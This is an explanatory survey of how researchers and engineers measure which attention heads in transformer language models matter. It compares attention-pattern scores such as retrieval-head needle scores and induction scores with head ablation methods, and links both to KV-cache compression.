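# Measuring which attention heads matter: removing tokens and heads versus reading attention patterns

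## Attention heads, and three ways one can matter

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A model has hundreds or thousands of heads. One may track the preceding word, another may copy a name from many pages back, and many contribute almost nothing to a given task. People who study or deploy these models want to know which heads a particular behaviour depends on. Some methods record which tokens each head attends to. Others remove a head, or part of the text available to it, and measure how much the output changes. The two approaches can pick out different heads because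 of how a head works.

### What one head computes

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back to it. The heads in a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to speak of a single head's contribution.

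The formulas here follow Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, a method for reducing the memory that long texts take up, and leave out details such as the encoding of position. At position *t* the head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices and obtains a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It then compares its query with the key of every position *j* up to *t*:

$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}$$

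Here *d* is the length of the query vector. This operation, the softmax, turns the raw match scores into positive shares that sum to one. The share $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the attention weight of token *j*. The head next averages the value vectors using those weights, and a fourth learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$, converts the average into an update to the residual stream:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \alpha_{t,j}\, v_j, \qquad \text{contribution} = W_O\, o_t$$

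A head's queries and keys determine where it reads, while its value matrix and output projection determine what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has to answer "Yuki" from a passage that mentions the Eiffel Tower. One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower", but its update points in a direction unrelated to the answer and adds almost nothing to the score of "Yuki". A second head puts only 0.08 there but raises that score by 1.3, so ranking the two by attention would pick the wrong one.

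A head can also pay high attention to a token and still produce a tiny update. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that the length of the head's output $o_t$ cannot exceed the attention-weighted sum of the lengths of the value vectors. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a token whose value vector has length 0.01, and the remaining 0.1 to tokens whose value vectors have length 1. Its output then has length at most 0.109, and nearly all of that bound comes from the tokens that received only 0.1 of the attention.

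### The KV cache and KV groups

A language model generates text one token at a time, and generating each token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Serving software stores these in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token of context.

Many models share keys and values between heads to keep the key-value cache small. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) introduced grouped-query attention, the arrangement now in common use. It divides a layer's query heads into groups, and each group shares one set of keys and values. They wanted to increase speed, because loading keys and values from memory at every step is a severe bottleneck. In their largest test model, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average task score fell from 47.2 to 47.1.

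Llama-3-8B, a model that recurs throughout this literature, has 32 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys and values (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). That makes 1,024 query heads in 256 KV groups, with four heads to a group. For each token, a group stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, so at two bytes a number the whole model stores 131,072 bytes per token of context. A million tokens (counted as 2^20) therefore take 137 GB, which matches the figure in *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) and is more than a single 80 GB processor can hold.

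Grouping matters when scoring heads because all the heads in a group share each token's cache entry. As Go and Park point out, dropping an entry therefore frees memory only when none of those heads needs it. In Llama-3-8B, a single head that needs distant tokens keeps them in memory for the other three heads in its group too.

### Attention sinks and streaming attention

An obvious way to shrink the cache is to keep only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, a score of how poorly a model predicts the next token (lower is better). Perplexity was 5,158 with only the last 1,024 tokens in the cache, but 5.40 with the first four tokens of the book and the last 1,020. It was 5.60 when the researchers replaced those first four tokens with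 line breaks, so the tokens' content probably mattered little.

Their explanation starts from the softmax. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and the first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) later traced the sink at the first position to a small subnetwork spanning two blocks of the model, and found that the sink arises from the structure of attention and requires no meaningful content. It is less clear whether the sink has any other function. The literature review in *BOS Summary* (2026) lists work that treats it as an implicit "no-op", a way for a head to leave the residual stream unchanged, and a newer argument that it encodes global information that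 affects the output.

Streaming attention keeps the sink tokens and the most recent tokens and discards those in between. DuoAttention gave streaming heads 64 sink tokens and 256 recent ones in its long-context tests. Such a head stores 320 entries whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million, but it can't attend to the discarded tokens.

### The needle test

The needle test checks whether a model can still reach the middle of a long text. The tester hides a short fact (the needle) in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks for it at the end. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a sentence that recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best activity for a visitor to San Francisco. They varied the length of the haystack from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and placed needles at ten depths. They also made sure that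 the model could not answer correctly from its own knowledge. When they disabled the heads that most often copied needle tokens into the answer, which they call retrieval heads, the model gave a fluent answer unrelated to the needle, recommending the Golden Gate Bridge.

The test is narrow because the answer usually appears word for word in the haystack, so a head that only copies text is enough to pass. Chroma's *Context Rot*, a software vendor's report on 18 models of the GPT-4.1 generation, found that models with near-perfect needle scores still became less reliable as inputs got longer, even on simple tasks. But this narrowness helps with finding heads, because the tester knows exactly which tokens hold the answer.

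### Three questions about one head

"Does this head matter?" can mean three things:

1. Does the head attend to the relevant tokens?
2. Does the output change if someone removes the head?
3. Does the output change if the head loses its distant tokens and keeps only the sinks and the recent ones?

Suppose a head always gives nearly all its attention to the previous token. The words "archive code 7304" appear far back in a text of 50,000 tokens. The text ends with "archive code", and the model has to supply the number. When the model processed "7304", this head added to that token's residual stream the information that the previous token was "code". A head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "7304" as a token that follows "code", and copies it.

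Our head scores zero on the first question, because when the model answers, the head attends to "archive", one token back, and not to the needle. It is essential on the second, because without it the number carries no label and the later head cannot find it. It scores zero again on the third. The preceding token is always among the recent ones, including when the model processed the needle, so streaming attention removes nothing the head uses. An engineer could therefore drop almost all of the head's cache but would have to keep the head itself.

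Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found eight heads like this in Pythia 1B, a small open model. They attend overwhelmingly to the preceding token. Xu tested the model on random sequences that contain a pair of tokens and later repeat the first, so the correct next token is the second. Removing the eight heads reduced accuracy from 4.05% to zero, while removing random heads from the same layers left it at 4.40%. The evidence has weaknesses, since the starting accuracy amounts to only about 81 correct answers in 2,000 and the control may have removed fewer than eight heads. Xu lists the same control figure for a separate removal of only three heads. Still, the mechanism matches the imagined example, and accuracy collapsed in the same way in two other models.

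Some heads show the opposite mismatch, with conspicuous attention but little effect. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tables of data, reports that removing one head with sharply focused attention changed almost nothing. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed single heads from three language models and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Heads that sent most of their attention to the first token were consistently dispensable. The token itself may still matter, since earlier work they cite found that models trained with a special first token can degrade badly without it.

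Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a network produces its behaviour, mostly want to answer the second question. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) studies how models learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Candidate explanations included induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Removing induction heads hurt performance. But in models with more than a billion parameters, it did no more damage than removing random heads when the researchers spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. Attention patterns can suggest such candidates, but the researchers had to remove heads to separate their effects.

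Engineers who want to save memory have to decide which heads keep a full cache, so they need to know which heads matter in the third way. *DuoAttention* therefore defines a retrieval head by how the output changes when the head is restricted to sinks and recent tokens. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) decide which heads keep full attention and which get linear attention, a mechanism that needs less memory and compute because it compresses the past into a state of fixed size. They found that heads within one layer differ sharply, with only a few contributing much to the right answer on a retrieval task. By choosing heads individually, they could run seven linear heads for every full one and match the long-context performance of a design that assigns attention types to whole layers, with three linear layers for every full one. However, they chose the heads with interpretability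 tools that test whether a head is necessary, and our imagined head would pass that test without needing full attention.

### Four choices in any measurement

To measure a head's effect, a researcher must choose the unit, the ablation (what to remove), the output to check for a change, and the data. Published studies differ on all four.

| Study | Unit | Ablation | Output | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
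| Xiao and colleagues (DuoAttention) | KV group | Drop the tokens between the sinks and the recent window | Final hidden state | Random passkeys hidden in long text |
| Gema and colleagues | Query head | Replace the head's query with its average | Overlap of the answer with a reference answer | Needle questions that require inference |
| Sok and colleagues | Query head | Set the head's output to zero | Accuracy | MMLU |
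| Xu | Set of heads | Set the heads' outputs to zero | Accuracy of the top prediction | Random tokens with a repeated pair |

The unit scored should match the decision, so saving cache memory calls for scores per KV group, while an explanation usually calls for scores per query head. Neither kind of score shows what heads do jointly. In the video transformers studied in *Beyond Head Importance* (2026), removing the quarter of heads with the most spatially local attention lowered accuracy by 43.6 percentage points, more than removing the quarter that ranked highest when scored individually.

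Ablations differ in what they pass to later layers. Setting a head's output to zero can give those layers an input unlike any in training, which is why Gema and colleagues substitute an average. Activation patching, which Tan and colleagues describe, replaces the head's output with its output on a second prompt, edited just enough to change the answer. Dropping tokens leaves the head running. Its attention weights on the remaining tokens increase so that they still sum to one, and the head still produces an output, which may be misleading.

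Changing which output is measured can reverse a ranking. Sok and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B by a quarter in two ways, once by removing the heads with the most attention on the first token and once with an established method called Wanda-SP. Wanda-SP gave better (lower) perplexity, at 10.75 against 20.55, but the attention-based method gave higher average accuracy on multiple-choice tasks, at 0.631 against 0.572.

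DuoAttention observes that a model can infer most tokens in natural text from nearby words, so such text offers little evidence of which heads retrieve distant facts. The paper instead uses prompts with ten 32-word passkeys scattered through a long text, and measures changes in the output only where the model has to recite them.

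## Scoring heads by where they attend

Attention profiling scores a head from its attention weights alone. A researcher runs the model on a text, records the weights, and calculates how much of each head's attention goes to the tokens that should matter. The model computes these weights anyway, so one run gives a score for every head, whereas removing the 1,024 heads of Llama-3-8B one by one takes 1,024 more runs. The scores are also easy to interpret, because anyone can check in the text which tokens a head attended to. Profiling is harder on long texts, because fast attention software doesn't keep the weights.

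### Counting copied tokens

Wu and colleagues built a score that many later studies adopt or adapt. It uses the needle test and follows the model's answer one token at a time. A head gets credit for a token if it meets two conditions at the step where the model generates that token:

1. The token is part of the needle.
2. The head's largest attention weight falls on that same token inside the needle.

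The score is the share of the needle that the head copies in this way:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens for which head *h* gets credit. If the model recites a ten-token needle in full and a head's largest weight is on the right token at nine of the ten steps, the head scores 0.9. The score doesn't depend on the size of that weight. At a given step, a head that puts 0.15 on the right token and less on every other token gets credit, while a head that puts 0.40 on the right token and 0.45 on an attention sink gets none.

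Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model. They used three needles, each with its own question and haystack, and tried each needle at 20 text lengths and ten depths. They averaged each head's scores and classified heads with an average of at least 0.1 as retrieval heads. The averages settled after a few tests.

In models of several sizes from four families, only about 3–6% of heads passed, and between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero. Some passing heads were active regardless of the text. In a version of Llama-2-7B with an extended context, 12 heads copied at least one needle token in every test. Weaker heads responded only to certain phrases, such as "in Dolores Park".

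Further training barely changed the scores. The correlation between a base model and its variants was above 0.8, whether developers had lengthened the context, trained the model to chat or split it into a mixture of experts (a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token). A team that has scored a base model's heads can therefore probably reuse the list for its variants. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, but this figure is not very informative because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

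The researchers then masked the top-scoring heads and tested the models on fresh needles. Masking 50 heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's needle score to below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads did much less damage. On questions about recent news articles, masking the top-scoring heads lowered Mistral-7B's F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) by up to 23.1%. The researchers had therefore used attention alone to find heads that the models needed, at least for tasks where the answer is in the text.

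Profiling also showed where the retrieval heads attend when retrieval fails. For some wrong answers, they attended to an irrelevant passage. When a model made up its answer, they mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

### Scores without a needle

In *RazorAttention*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2025) find heads by giving the model 2,500 random tokens, repeated four times, instead of written test questions. Because the tokens form no meaningful text, it is easier to see how heads respond to repetition itself.

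They look for two patterns. Suppose the sequence is A B C D E A B C D E and the model has just read the second B. An echo head attends to the first B. An induction head attends to the C after it, which is the token the model should predict next. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the induction score as a formula, for a sequence of *N* tokens that appears twice:

$$\text{induction}(h) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1} \alpha_{N+j,\;j+1}$$

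The *j*-th token of the second copy is at position *N* + *j*, and position *j* + 1 holds the token that came after it in the first copy. The score is the average weight on the token to be copied. Unlike the needle score, it depends on the size of the weight.

RazorAttention keeps a full cache for the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores. The other heads keep four sink tokens and a window of at least 4,000 recent ones. Tang and colleagues tested this choice on Qwen1.5-7B with three sets of questions about documents. The average score was 44.8 with a full cache for every head and 37.0 when all heads kept only recent tokens. Restoring the full cache to a random 15% of heads raised the average only to 37.6, but restoring it to the 15% with high induction or echo scores raised the average to 44.4.

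This is good evidence for profiling, because the heads chosen on meaningless text were the ones that needed distant tokens in real documents. Performance on the harder needle test still fell clearly until the researchers gave the other heads a "compensation token", whose key and value are the averages of the dropped tokens' keys and values. Choosing 15% of heads is also generous, since only 3–6% pass the needle criterion.

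Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Model Tells You What to Discard*, start from the cache. Their method, FastGen, considers five caches for each head, each containing everything in the one before:

1. special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text
2. punctuation
3. the tokens that have received the most attention so far
4. the most recent tokens
5. all tokens

FastGen chooses the cheapest cache *C* that nearly reproduces the head's attention on the prompt:

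$$\min_C \; \text{memory}(C) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |A - \text{softmax}(QK_C^T)| \le 1 - T$$

*A* is the head's full table of attention weights, *Q* holds its queries, $K_C$ holds the keys that remain in the cache, and *T* is the share of the attention that the cache must recover. With *T* at 0.95, a head can lose tokens as long as the table computed from *Q* and $K_C$ stays within 0.05 of *A*. A head that attends broadly across the text fails this condition with every smaller cache, so it keeps all its tokens.

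The search took 0.11 seconds on the 65-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, which needed 31 seconds to generate 128 tokens, so FastGen can repeat it for every prompt. To measure quality, Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with those it gave with a full cache. A win rate of 50% would mean no loss. With *T* at 0.98, FastGen discarded 36.0% of the cache and won 49.8% of comparisons. With *T* at 0.93, it discarded 56.3% and won 40.9%, so evidently some of the 7% of attention that this setting can lose matters. The savings also depend on the model. A *T* of 0.98 freed only 16.9% of the cache in the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers measured memory on sequences of 512 tokens, so these results provide little evidence about retrieval from long texts.

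Another group of scores adds up the attention on text that someone has marked as relevant. *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026) adds up the attention from the last token of the prompt and keeps the five heads with the highest totals. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) averages over all the tokens of the question, and *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) also subtracts the attention that the same text receives when the question is uninformative. A head can score well on these measures without copying anything word for word, and a weight of 0.40 on the evidence counts even when an attention sink has 0.45.

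### What attention weights leave out

A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its attention weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both in BERT, an early transformer with 144 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. For each token they calculated the length of the vector that it adds to the head's contribution:

$$\lVert \alpha_{t,j}\, W_O v_j \rVert$$

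Earlier studies had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to separator tokens, which mark where a passage ends. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens contribute little, because their vectors are short where the attention is high. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

The objection therefore applies more to FastGen's rule, which counts attention on special tokens and punctuation in full towards the share recovered. It applies less to a needle score because needles consist mostly of ordinary words. Attention can still mislead among words, since rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75) but their attention weights were almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). Attention alone would then understate what a head takes from an unusual name or term, which is often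 the answer to a long-context question.

Vector length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction, which was the problem with the "Eiffel Tower" head. Gema and colleagues' method, logit-contribution scoring, accounts for direction.

Another weakness of the needle score is that it recognises only verbatim copying. Suppose the needle recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park and the model answers "have lunch outdoors". None of those words is in the needle, so every head scores zero, including whichever head supplied the information. Gema and colleagues give the example of a head that produces "France" by attending to "Paris". Summing the attention on the needle would detect such a head, but it would also detect one that attends to "Paris" and contributes nothing.

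*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) tested how much attention adds to a measure of output in models that process images as well as text. It separated "pointers", which attend to the relevant material, from "writers", whose output contains recoverable information about the answer. Removing heads that were both reduced accuracy most consistently. Removing heads that were only pointers had a weaker and less regular effect, and removing those that were only writers was hardly distinguishable from removing random heads. In these models, attention was informative mainly when combined with evidence about the output.

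### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 researchers debated a closely related question, whether attention weights show which words led a model to its prediction. The debate was about words rather than heads, and it mostly concerned attention layers added on top of recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in sequence.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions. They first compared the weights in a recurrent network with other measures of a word's importance and found weak agreement. The rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of deleting it was about 0.3 in film reviews and about 0.1 in posts to online newsgroups. Agreement was much better in a simple model that processed each word separately, which suggests that the recurrent network was mixing information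 between words before attention was applied.

Jain and Wallace also argued that very different attention weights can produce the same prediction. For each text, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", but alternative weights that put the attention on "was" left the prediction unchanged. They reasoned that the two words can't both be responsible. In some cases, changing the attention did change the prediction. For example, when the model identified patients with diabetes from hospital notes, a few telltale words seemed to determine the prediction.

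Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this more directly by setting the largest attention weight to zero, rescaling the others to sum to one, and measuring the change in the output. This usually had more effect than removing a random weight, but it seldom changed the model's decision. They also removed weights in order until the decision changed. Ordering them by gradient, which measures how sensitive the decision is to each weight, often took fewer removals than ordering them by size. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

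Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had edited the weights by hand for one text at a time, although a model learns its attention together with everything else. Nor does the existence of a second explanation make the first one false. They ran several tests of their own:

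- They forced the model to spread its attention evenly. On one set of news articles the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needed attention there, so data of this kind cannot settle the question.
- They trained entire models to give the same predictions with different attention. This worked, but the weights diverged less than when Jain and Wallace edited them text by text.
- They used the weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with even weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently.

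The last result is the strongest point in favour of attention because it shows that the original weights contain information, useful outside the model, about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that a model can reach the same predictions with quite different attention, which they said should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation. If a plausible account of a prediction is enough, attention can often provide one. Choosing heads requires more than a plausible account, because an engineer who restricts a head's cache needs to know what the model will do afterwards.

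The debate was never settled. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone should use attention to find out which words matter when saliency methods exist for that purpose. These methods estimate each input token's effect on the prediction, for example from gradients. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side.

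Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, took a more practical approach. They wanted to predict how much a passage influences a model's answer, meaning how much less likely the answer becomes without it. Simply averaging attention over all heads is unreliable, so they gave each head its own coefficient:

$$\text{influence}(s) = \sum_h \theta_h\, A_h(s)$$

Here $A_h(s)$ is the attention that head *h* gives to passage *s*, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficients $\theta_h$ were learned by removing random passages from a set of training examples and recording how the probability of the answer changed. After that, scoring the passages in a new text requires only the attention weights. The predictions were about as good as those of methods that run many ablations on every text, and took several times less computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution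 Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using the attention of all 1,152 heads in one model.

Attention weights can evidently predict the effect of removing text, once someone has used ablations to find which heads to rely on. But the coefficients do not measure how much each head matters, because one head may reliably attend to the influential passage while another head carries that passage's content to the answer.

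### Different scores, different heads

Even researchers who use the needle score choose different cut-offs. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, keep the cut-off of 0.1 for Llama-3.1 but lower it to 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo-3, after pilot experiments. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses 0.01, which includes a head that copies one needle token in a hundred.

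Ma and Okazaki also tested whether the score picks out useful heads by training each model to prefer its own answers to those of a copy with its retrieval heads masked. On a benchmark of long-context tasks with 128,000-token inputs, this training raised Llama-3.1-8B's result from 46.40 to 48.68. Masking the same number of other heads, chosen at random, raised it to 47.19, so about a third of the gain did not depend on finding retrieval heads. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 44.73 to 45.62. Masking random heads worked slightly better for Qwen3-8B at that length (45.86), but worse at all shorter lengths. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference between the models to retrieval scores being less concentrated in a few heads in Qwen3.

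A more basic problem is that two reasonable attention scores can select different heads in the same model. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, hid random five-character passphrases in books and scored every head in two ways. The first score, a simplified version of the needle criterion, was how often a head's largest attention weight fell on the needle at the point where the answer begins. The second, stricter score measured attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 on OLMo-2-7B.

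Bayram then compared the lists of top heads under each score. Of all the heads listed, 47% were on both lists for OLMo and 22% for Qwen2.5-7B. If the lists are equally long, each shares about 64% of its heads with the other on OLMo and 36% on Qwen. The number of heads above the cut-off also varied with the lengths of text in the test, from 81 to 95 on OLMo.

The choice of score mattered for some of Bayram's results. One experiment disabled the components of the position encoding that help a head tell distant positions apart, which should harm recall when done in retrieval heads but not in other heads. On Mistral, this difference was clear only when the stricter score was used to select the heads. Another finding, about how strongly retrieval heads use different parts of their query vectors, had the same direction under both scores, even on Qwen, where the two lists of heads had little overlap.

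Masking the 87 heads that the simpler score selected on OLMo cut accuracy on the passphrase task from 100% to zero, while masking 87 random heads had no effect. So the list included heads that the task depends on. But a list can pass this test even if it includes many unnecessary heads or omits other important ones.

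## Removing whole heads and comparing with controls

Researchers can remove heads (head ablation) to score them directly or to check another score, such as Wu and colleagues' needle score. In both uses, an unimportant head can look essential if they choose a poor replacement for its output or a poor comparison for the result.

### The first pruning studies

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set heads' outputs to zero in a trained English–French translation model and in a trained version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. They removed the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder (the part that reads the source sentence) one at a time. Only eight removals changed BLEU significantly, and four of them improved it.

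"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" reduced individual layers to their single best head. For most layers, the model performed about as well as before, but doing this to the last layer that attends from the translation to the source sentence lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU. When heads were removed progressively from the whole model, the translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% before performance fell sharply. Most heads could therefore be removed individually but not all together, since the remaining heads can compensate for a missing one.

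In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) attached a learned gate to each of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian translation model and penalised the model for keeping gates open. Removing 38 heads this way lowered BLEU by only 0.15, and removing 44 from a model for film subtitles lowered it by 0.25. The heads that remained longest had recognisable functions, such as attending to the adjacent word or linking a verb to its subject.

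However, Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over work from the others. Their result shows how few heads a model can learn to use. Michel and colleagues left the other weights unchanged and measured which heads the trained model already used. This probably explains part of the difference between removing 20% and 79% of the heads.

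Voita and colleagues also estimated each head's contribution to the model's top prediction by tracing that prediction back through the network. They compared this estimate with the average of the head's largest attention weights, and the two agreed reasonably well. The clear exception was the most influential head in the first layer, which spread its attention widely, although its largest weight often fell on the rarest words in the sentence.

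Later studies still removed whole heads but interpreted the results more cautiously. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a shift from replacing a head's output with zeros to replacing it with its average output. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites evidence that a head's effect depends on the context and on other heads, so a head that seems redundant on one test may still be useful elsewhere.

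### Choosing a replacement

Before choosing a replacement, a researcher has to check that the code removes the intended head. Software usually concatenates the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplies them by an output projection matrix. Each head has its own block of numbers before the projection, but afterwards every number mixes all the heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that set a block to zero after the projection. On GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists shared no heads.

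Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can harm the model's performance. Deletion removes information that the head supplied about the text, and only this harm reflects what the head contributed. Spoofing inserts false information, or a combination of signals that later layers never received in training.

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and relies entirely on one head to tell them apart. If we remove the head's output, the model should give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If we instead replace that output with the head's output from a case where the other answer is correct, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite.

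Li and Janson compared replacements in GPT-2 small on a standard task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated each head and feed-forward block in turn and measured how much the predictions changed. The table shows the average change and how closely each method's ranking agreed with the ranking from matched prompts.

| Replacement | Question it answers | Average change | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
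|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Does the model need anything the head adds? | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| The head's mean output | Does the output need to vary with the text? | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Its output on a random other text (resample ablation) | Does the output need to fit this text? | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Its output on a matched prompt (counterfactual ablation) | Does the head carry the difference between the prompts? | 0.0296 | 1 |
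| The best constant (optimal ablation) | How well can the model do without information from the head? | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

**Zero.** *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average:

$$o_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both the constant part of a head's output and the part that varies with the text. If a head adds the same vector to every text, its output carries no information about the text, but later layers may still depend on that vector, so removing it can damage the model's performance. Zero ablation is still the right choice for an engineer who plans to delete the head.

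**Mean ablation** keeps $\mu_h$ and removes only $\delta_h(x)$. The mean is the ideal constant if the rest of the model responds linearly to the head, but it usually doesn't, and the average of many outputs may resemble none of them. The average can also retain information that the prompts share. If every prompt calls for a name, for example, it can still indicate that the answer is a name. Li and Janson found that an average taken at the last positions can even identify a particular prompt, because only the longest prompts reach those positions. They pooled the late positions to avoid this.

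*Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It treated a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely. The choice between zeros and means may matter less for heads with strong effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads most important for school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

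Resample ablation replaces a head's output with one that the same head produced on another text. The replacement is an output the head really produces, but it may conflict with the other heads' outputs. Matched prompts reduce this problem by changing only one detail. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Swapping a head's output between these prompts shows whether the head helps to identify the landmark, but not whether it helps the model recognise that the answer is a place.

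The heads a test detects can depend on which words are changed in the input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, altered sentences like the one about Mary and John, then restored one head at a time to its original output. They detected at most one of the three heads known to copy the answer when they changed only the repeated name, but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first two names instead.

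They also tried adding random noise to the repeated name. The three copying heads normally put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they put 0.26 on it and 0.21 on the other name. Swapping in a real name instead preserved their usual pattern. The noise disrupted how these heads work as well as removing information, so the heads identified this way may not be the ones that matter in normal use.

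Restoring a head and removing it also test different things. If a behaviour needs both of two heads, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either head is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but removing one doesn't break it, so an ablation can miss a head that has a backup.

**The best constant.** Optimal ablation searches for the constant that does the least damage:

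$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_h(x,a)\big)$$

*M(x)* is the model's original prediction, $M_h(x,a)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at *a*, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Li and Janson start with the mean as the constant and improve it by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the text can do better than the ideal $a^*$, because a randomly chosen replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant.

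Any additional damage from zeros, means or random outputs must therefore be spoofing. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as means and 17.7% as much as random outputs. These figures come from one small model and one task, but they give good reason to distrust the size of a zero-ablation effect. Optimal ablation also has problems, because some heads may have no neutral output, and a well-chosen constant may activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task.

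### Estimating the effect from gradients

A gradient gives an approximate ablation score for every head at once. Extending the slope of the loss *L* from the head's actual output $o_h$ to the replacement *a* gives an estimate of the full effect:

$$L(a) - L(o_h) \approx (a - o_h) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_h}$$

Michel and colleagues used this idea with *a* = 0 and averaged the size of the estimate over many texts:

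$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| o_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial o_h(x)} \right|$$

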